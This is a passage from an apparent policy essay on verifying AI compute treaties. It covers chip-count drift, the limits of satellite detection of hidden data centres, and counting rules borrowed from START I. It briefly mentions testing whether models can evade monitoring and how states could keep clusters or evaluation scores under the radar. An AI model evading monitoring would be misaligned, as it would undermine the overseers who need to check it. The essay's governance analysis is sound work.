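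This does not mean that each chip became useful seven times as quickly, because loss also falls when a developer uses more chips. Radar Digital also notes that measures of capability did not accelerate as much. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, suggests that the jump occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent rate may not last. The data are therefore weaker evidence of drift than Anthropic's figures, which directly concern how much computation a capable model needs.

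### Drift that all parties share and drift that favours one

A treaty meant only to keep rivals equal could still work if the count's meaning drifted equally for all parties, just as it could if all were undercounted equally. Two parties with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would still be equal after two years of sixfold gains.

A treaty meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level would fail if capacity grew this quickly under a fixed cap. In the error budget's example, a cap of 100,000 was supposed to keep each party's real capacity below 150,000. Even with no hidden chips, sixfold yearly gains would use up that margin in less than three months, and threefold gains would do so in about four and a half.

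Uneven drift also upsets the balance between the parties. Suppose each has 100,000 chips, and one party's methods improve sixfold a year while the other's improve threefold. After two years the first would have the equivalent of 3.6 million chips and the second 900,000. The first party's share would rise from 50% to 80% without any change in the count.

By 2009, START I's warhead count had become misleading. It credited the United States with about 60% of the combined American and Russian total, when the real share was about 45%. START I's error overstated American strength, whereas a chip count would understate the strength of the party with better methods, and its rival might not know.

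The meaning of a chip count probably drifts unevenly across AI developers, because companies keep their best methods secret. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

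Governments could reduce this unevenness by requiring developers to publish their methods. backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, describes a proposal called Plan A that would make such progress public, assuming that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to use it. Anthropic's low training figures make that assumption less safe. Publication would help the parties keep pace with each other, but would also give the methods to anyone with a hidden cluster.

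### Where enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of computation below which a measure stops working. Searching for hidden chips reaches that point before monitoring known chips or tracking new ones does.

Monitoring known chips remains fairly effective because inspectors can watch each chip wherever it is, but it costs more as more operators become capable of a violation. Tracking new chips also remains possible because few factories can make them. If dangerous work eventually required only simpler chips, somebody might build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centres that inspectors would need to look for by then.

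Satellites become unreliable for finding sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely because smaller sites can do without cooling towers. A site with 10,000 has an unusual appearance, with an array of towers on a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. There are also more small sites to search. Worldwide, there may be anywhere from 1,325 to 30,000 data centres at least as large as a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 would use about as much electricity as an ordinary commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

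The estimates of training efficiency give a rough idea of how long a cap would remain enforceable. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a dangerous project that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents at the start would need only 10,000 after about 15 months, and 1,000 after about 30. If it improved threefold a year, those reductions would take about 25 and 50 months. A cap that the parties could enforce at first could therefore become unenforceable within a few years, even if nobody acquired another chip.

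Even if inspectors tracked every new chip, any older ones they had missed would become more useful each year. With sixfold gains a year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could do after two years what would have taken 36,000 at the start. This may overstate the danger, because a secret project might not have its rivals' best methods, and some of those methods may work poorly on small clusters. Still, the capacity of a party's undeclared stock, H in the error budget, would grow without any new smuggling.

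### Limiting capability instead of chips

Some people take a third view, that drift will make any fixed chip count lose its meaning and that rules should instead limit what AI models can do. Each cause of drift changes how capable a model a given number of chips can produce. With a limit on capability, negotiators would not have to predict how quickly training methods will improve, and parties could use as many chips as they liked for harmless work.

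Recent models support this argument. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes a similar comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. A rule that measured only the inputs to pretraining, or only its immediate results, would have missed these differences.

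Pachocki's own proposal is partly a limit on capability. He wants developers to use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each company would agree not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better pretraining methods as well as more chips, so it would remain meaningful for longer than a chip count.

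But loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have captured little of the company's progress in that period. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. He would test finished models' capabilities and whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work.

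Both proposals concern companies pacing their own development. Rival states would find it much harder to verify capability than to verify a number of chips. A missile inspector could count covered objects without learning how a warhead worked, but an evaluator has to use the model, and the result depends on the test. Mowshowitz notes that even loss is hard to compare between developers, because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's capability scores also come from tests whose settings vary. A state could exploit such differences to keep its models' scores below a limit.

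It is getting harder to test what AI models can do. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governance plans gave them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The problem is especially serious for a limit, which requires evidence that a model cannot do something. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that few tests are still hard enough to provide that evidence. Unsolved problems could replace them, but a model that failed to solve those might still have other dangerous abilities.

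Access is another obstacle. Anthropic agreed to give METR an unusual amount of access, and even so, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. A government that refused to let inspectors see its bombs would probably be at least as reluctant to let a rival test its most capable models.

Evaluators also cannot test a model that hasn't been trained yet or that they don't know exists. To enforce a capability limit, states would still need to find the clusters where a rival could secretly train a model. Capability tests could therefore help states monitor declared data centres, but they would not remove the need to account for chips.

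## Provisions that keep an agreed inaccuracy within bounds

If states have to keep counting chips, and the meaning of any count will drift, a treaty needs rules that limit how wrong its numbers can become. START I had several. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the US government's commentary on START I, describes a "warhead" as a unit of account, not a physical object. The negotiators knew the totals were artificial, so they limited how many weapons could benefit from an inaccurate number and what a party could do with the room it gained under the treaty's limits. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has a few comparable rules for chips. The other chip rules described here are inferences from START I.

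### A quota on discounted bombers

Article III, as printed in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, limited the discount for bombers with long-range cruise missiles to the first 150 American aircraft and the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional bomber's warhead count was the maximum number of cruise missiles that any aircraft of its type and variant could carry. A 151st American bomber would have counted as 12 warheads if it was a B-52G and 20 if it was a B-52H, although some B-52Hs had room for only 12.

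The quota stopped either side from multiplying the undercount by building more bombers. It worked together with a clause that barred the United States from fitting more than 20 of these missiles to a bomber and the Soviet Union from fitting more than 16. Each side had to exhibit its bombers to show that they met this limit. The most that could go uncounted was therefore

United States: 150 × (20 − 10) = 1,500

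Soviet Union: 180 × (16 − 8) = 1,440

The United States had pushed for counting bombers at a discount, according to the Arms Control Association. The American commentary describes the fuller count for bombers above the quota as a compromise to ease Soviet concerns about the undercount.

The quota did not cover bombers without long-range cruise missiles. Each of those bombers counted as one warhead, no matter how many a party had. New START had no quota at all, and the Heritage Foundation pointed out that it also dropped the limit of 16 to 20 cruise missiles per bomber.

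For chips, a quota could limit the discount suggested earlier for small groups of chips with slow outside connections. Suppose that each chip in such a group is really worth one H100 but counts as half, under a cap of 100,000 units. Without a quota, a party could fill its cap with 200,000 of them. If the discount covered only the first 50,000 chips, those would use up 25,000 units and leave room for 75,000 others, or 125,000 in all. In the terms of the error budget, if the rule counts all other chips accurately, the treaty works when

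L + q(c − a) + H < D

where q is the quota, c is the true capacity of a discounted chip and a is the number of units it counts as. With D at 150,000, this treaty could tolerate almost 25,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The undercount is now a fixed amount, so it would not grow if the parties later raised the cap.

The quota would also need an equivalent of the limit on cruise missiles per bomber. If owners replaced the discounted chips with models three times as fast that still counted as half a unit each, the uncounted capacity would rise from 25,000 to 125,000 units. The treaty could prevent this by restricting the discount to named models.

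### Separate ceilings

A discount on one weapon leaves a party more room under the total limit for others. START I restricted this by allowing no more than 4,900 of the 6,000 counted warheads on ballistic missiles. In Norris and Cochran's example, 95 American bombers would have carried 1,600 cruise missiles but counted as 950 warheads. If the United States had had no other bombers, an accurate count would have left room for 4,400 ballistic missile warheads, and the discounted count would have left room for 5,050. The 4,900 ceiling would have blocked only 150 of the 650 warheads added by the discount. It was more effective against the discount for bombers without cruise missiles, which counted as one warhead each. A party with 60 such bombers and no others would have had room for 5,940 ballistic missile warheads, and the ceiling would have blocked 1,040 of them.

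New START had no such ceiling on missile warheads, which was part of Kristensen's objection to its bomber rule. Article II of the *New START Treaty* let each party decide the composition of its own forces. With 60 bombers counted as 60 warheads, the United States could have put 1,490 warheads on missiles. A ceiling proportional to START I's would have allowed about 1,266.

New START deliberately omitted a ceiling on discounted weapons. Such a ceiling makes a discount safer, but it also prevents a party from choosing the mix of weapons it considers best. Gottemoeller told the Senate that New START took this flexibility from the Moscow Treaty and that it would be important to American security as reductions continued.

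START I set tighter limits on the weapons that worried the United States most. It allowed 154 heavy missiles with 1,540 counted warheads, half of what the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union could not meet the warhead limit by declaring that each missile carried fewer, because the treaty prohibited any reduction in the number credited to a heavy missile. The treaty also limited each side's total throw-weight, the weight that its missiles could carry towards their targets, to 3,600 tonnes. This meant a 46% cut for the Soviet Union and none for the United States. The throw-weight limit restricted how much missiles could carry even if the treaty counted too few warheads on some of them.

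A chip treaty could likewise set a lower ceiling for the chips most useful in large training runs. In the example above, the 50,000 discounted chips leave 75,000 units for training chips, whereas an accurate count would leave 50,000. A ceiling of 50,000 units on training chips would prevent the party from using the discount to acquire more of them.

The class would be hard to define. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States had to update its export-control criteria for AI chips because it is difficult to write a definition that still works when chip production changes. Manufacturers would also have a reason to design chips that fall just outside the class. START I avoided this problem for heavy missiles by banning new types. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to the same solution, since it would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Without such a restriction,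 the parties to a treaty would have to revise the definition regularly.

### A minimum number for new missiles

Because START I normally counted a missile type by its flight tests, an owner could have lowered the count by testing a large new missile with only a few re-entry vehicles. The treaty therefore set a minimum for new missiles with a single re-entry vehicle, and for those that carried several on a front section of an existing design:

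minimum = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down

Suppose a hypothetical missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighs 150 kilograms. Since 0.4 × 2,000 ÷ 150 = 5.3, the missile would count as at least five warheads. It would count as five even if its owner had tested it with three.

The 40% figure was a compromise. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, modern missiles used about half their throw-weight for re-entry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the equipment that releases the vehicles. The Soviet Union insisted on 40% because some of its less efficient designs might use less than half. The invented missile would count as six at 50%, so the 40% rule could still undercount an efficient design, but not by much.

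The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* describes a separate set of agreed procedures for determining throw-weight, so a party could not simply declare a low figure. The main way around the minimum was to give a missile a fundamentally new kind of front section. Until the two sides agreed whether the 40% rule applied to it, the missile would count at its tested number, so its owner could gain by refusing to agree. The treaty limited this advantage by allowing each side no more than two such types.

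Chip makers could understate a product in much the same way, by submitting it for testing with software that limits its speed and removing the limit later. A minimum based on the chip's physical size would make this less useful. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. Suppose the parties agreed that any AI chip must count for at least 40% of what an H100 achieves per transistor. A new chip with 100 billion transistors would then count as at least

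0.4 × 100 ÷ 80 = 0.5 H100-equivalents

A chip with a minimum of 0.5 would count as 0.5 if it scored 0.3 in the laboratory, and as 1.5 if it scored 1.5. Silicon area might be easier to check than the number of transistors, and US export rules already use area to calculate performance density. A minimum based on either measure would overcount chips that use much of their silicon for something other than arithmetic. It would also become too low as designers got more speed from each transistor.

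### Credit for removing warheads

A party that takes warheads off its missiles will want a lower count, but it may later put them back. START I limited the credit for such reductions to 1,250 warheads at any one time. The United States could use this allowance for the Minuteman III and two other types of missile, which together could account for no more than 500 of the warheads. Cutting all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 and left 250. For every missile except the Minuteman III, the count could fall by no more than four warheads after the treaty was signed. A party could not raise a missile's count once it had lowered it, and it had to keep missiles of the same type with different counts at different bases.

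The owner also had to replace the platform that holds the re-entry vehicles on every Minuteman III with a reduced number, and on other missiles if the reduction was more than two. A platform with fewer places would make the missile harder to reload. But the American commentary acknowledges that the treaty did not define the platform, let each side decide what to destroy, and provided no way to verify the destruction. The overall limit on reductions was therefore the more dependable safeguard, because a party that secretly reversed every reduction would gain at most 1,250 warheads, or 21% of the treaty's total limit on warheads.

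The negotiators could not fully check a Soviet reduction in the number of warheads on the SS-N-18, a submarine missile. The two sides had agreed in 1987 to count each missile as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet officials said they had already reduced every missile to three warheads and destroyed the old warhead platforms, and the Soviet foreign minister confirmed this in a letter. The United States accepted the lower number, but the treaty counted the reduction of four warheads per missile against the Soviet allowance of 1,250.

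These restrictions had a price. They are part of the reason why START I so badly overcounted American warheads by 2009.

An owner might ask for a lower rating after disabling part of a chip or slowing its links to other chips. A treaty could grant this only for permanent physical changes, since an owner can reverse a software limit. It could also cap the total reduction for each party. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter rule for chips that owners retire. Broken or surplus chips would still count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, and owners could not sell the parts without permission.

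### Counting by speed or memory, whichever is larger

The draft also guards against chips that are weak by one measure and strong by another. Its threshold of 16 H100s applies separately to speed (a TPP of 253,184) and to memory (1,280 gigabytes), and a group of chips that exceeds either limit falls under monitoring. The table applies both limits to four Nvidia chips, treating the H200 and H100 as equally fast.

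| Chip | Smallest group above the speed threshold | Smallest group above the memory threshold | Monitoring begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| H20 | 107 | 14 | 14 |
| B300 (at its 4-bit speed) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test makes the most difference for the H20, which has low speed and a large memory. The draft lets an owner keep 13 H20s unmonitored, whereas a limit based only on speed would allow 106, which together have as much memory as 127 H100s.

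This is strict if the only concern is a training run at one site. Fourteen H20s have the arithmetic speed of about two H100s and would need about 15 years to reach the draft's banned level of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues say they added the memory threshold to prevent illicit training spread across many small groups, which could add up to a much larger total.

The draft treats the size of a training run similarly, counting either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer therefore could not halve its count by switching to 8-bit numbers, even though each operation would then handle numbers half as long.

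Applying the test to a cap on each party's stock, rather than to clusters, is an inference. If every chip counted by its larger measure, an H20 would count as 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15, and a cap of 100,000 units would allow about 83,000 H20s instead of 668,000. No chip could count for less than its speed or its memory, but some would be greatly overcounted. Owners of Huawei's Ascend 950PR would have good reason to object, because its memory capacity would make it count as 1.6 H100s although it has only about half the H100's speed and memory bandwidth.

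A treaty could reduce this overcount by adding up speed and memory separately, as Scher and colleagues do within a cluster. Suppose a party has 10,000 chips with twice the speed of an H100 and half the memory, and 10,000 with half the speed and twice the memory. If each chip counts by its larger measure, the total is 40,000 H100-equivalents. If the treaty adds up each measure separately, the party has 25,000 H100-equivalents of speed and 25,000 of memory. Separate totals, which START I used for warheads and throw-weight, seem fairer to a party with a mixed stock.

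### Ways to change the ratings

None of these rules would prevent drift, so the parties would also need a way to revise the ratings. START I and New START each had a standing commission with representatives from both parties. The first numbered agreement of START I's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, reached in October 1992, added an annex to one of the treaty's protocols. A later agreement changed the limits on launchers at space-launch sites.

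New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had narrower powers than a chip treaty would need. It could change the treaty's Protocol, which contained the detailed procedures, but only in ways that did not affect substantive rights or obligations. One of its early decisions, *Agreement Number 2* (2012), concerned how much missile-test data each side would provide. The treaty itself counted each bomber as one warhead, so changing that rule would have required an amendment ratified by both countries.

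A new chip rating would almost certainly affect substantive rights. If the rating of a TPUv7 rose from 2.3 to 2.8, the number of these chips allowed under a cap of 100,000 would fall from about 43,500 to 35,700. A commission with the same powers as New START's could decide how laboratories test chips but could not use the results to change ratings. A chip treaty would have to give its commission that power explicitly, perhaps with a limit on how much it could change a rating in one year.

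Even a commission with enough power can deadlock, because each side can refuse to agree, so it matters which rule applies in the meantime. Under START I, neither side could convert a mobile launcher to a different missile until the commission had agreed on procedures, which gave each side a veto. But if the parties disagreed about whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon, its owner could deploy it while they argued. With chips, the owner would have a reason to delay agreement if the provisional rating were low, and its rival would if the rating were high. The high rating is safer for a cap meant to prevent dangerous training, since the error would then be an overcount.

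Ratification can cause deadlock even after a commission has agreed, as it did with START II. According to the US *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian parliament decided in 2000 that the treaty could enter into force only if the United States ratified missile defence agreements that another commission had reached in 1997.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body act in an emergency before the executive council approves. This official could, for example, immediately lower the monitoring threshold from 16 H100s to eight. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval. This allows a quick response, but either country could bring back the old threshold even if the danger remained.

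Scheduled re-rating, say once a year, would make it harder for a party to avoid revisiting the ratings, but buyers would also know when to stockpile. If chips already owned kept their old rating, a party that expected the TPUv7 to rise to 2.8 could fill its cap with 43,500 of them beforehand and permanently hold about 121,700 real H100-equivalents. If the new rating applied to old chips as well, the same party would be over the cap and have to give up about 7,800 chips, so it would try to block the change. A workable compromise might apply the new rating to all chips but allow time to comply, as START I did by spreading its reductions over seven years. The annual production limits in Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict how much a party could buy in advance.

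An automatic index would remove the need for a vote. The treaty could reduce the cap each year by a formula based on improvements in training efficiency, much as the 40% rule produced a number for most new missiles without negotiation. But that rule relied on throw-weight, a physical quantity, while estimates of efficiency gains range from threefold to sixfold a year. If the index assumed threefold gains and actual gains were sixfold, the cap would permit four times the intended capacity after two years. Developers could also keep the index low by hiding their best methods. If the index assumed sixfold gains, a cap of 100,000 would fall to about 16,700 after one year, which few governments would accept.

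An expiry date keeps a bad rating from lasting forever, but it can also end the treaty. START I ran for 15 years and New START for ten, with an extension of up to five. Those terms suited missiles that stayed in service for decades, but they would be much too long for chip ratings. As the date approaches, each party also has a reason to prepare for the end of the limits, for example by building chip factories it could use for unrestricted production.

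The parties could reduce that risk by letting the table of ratings expire while keeping the cap in force. Any chip without a current rating would then count by the larger of its published peak speed and its memory capacity. That would usually be worse for owners than a negotiated rating, so they would want a new table. Their rivals might be content to let the old table lapse, but the resulting error would normally be an overcount.
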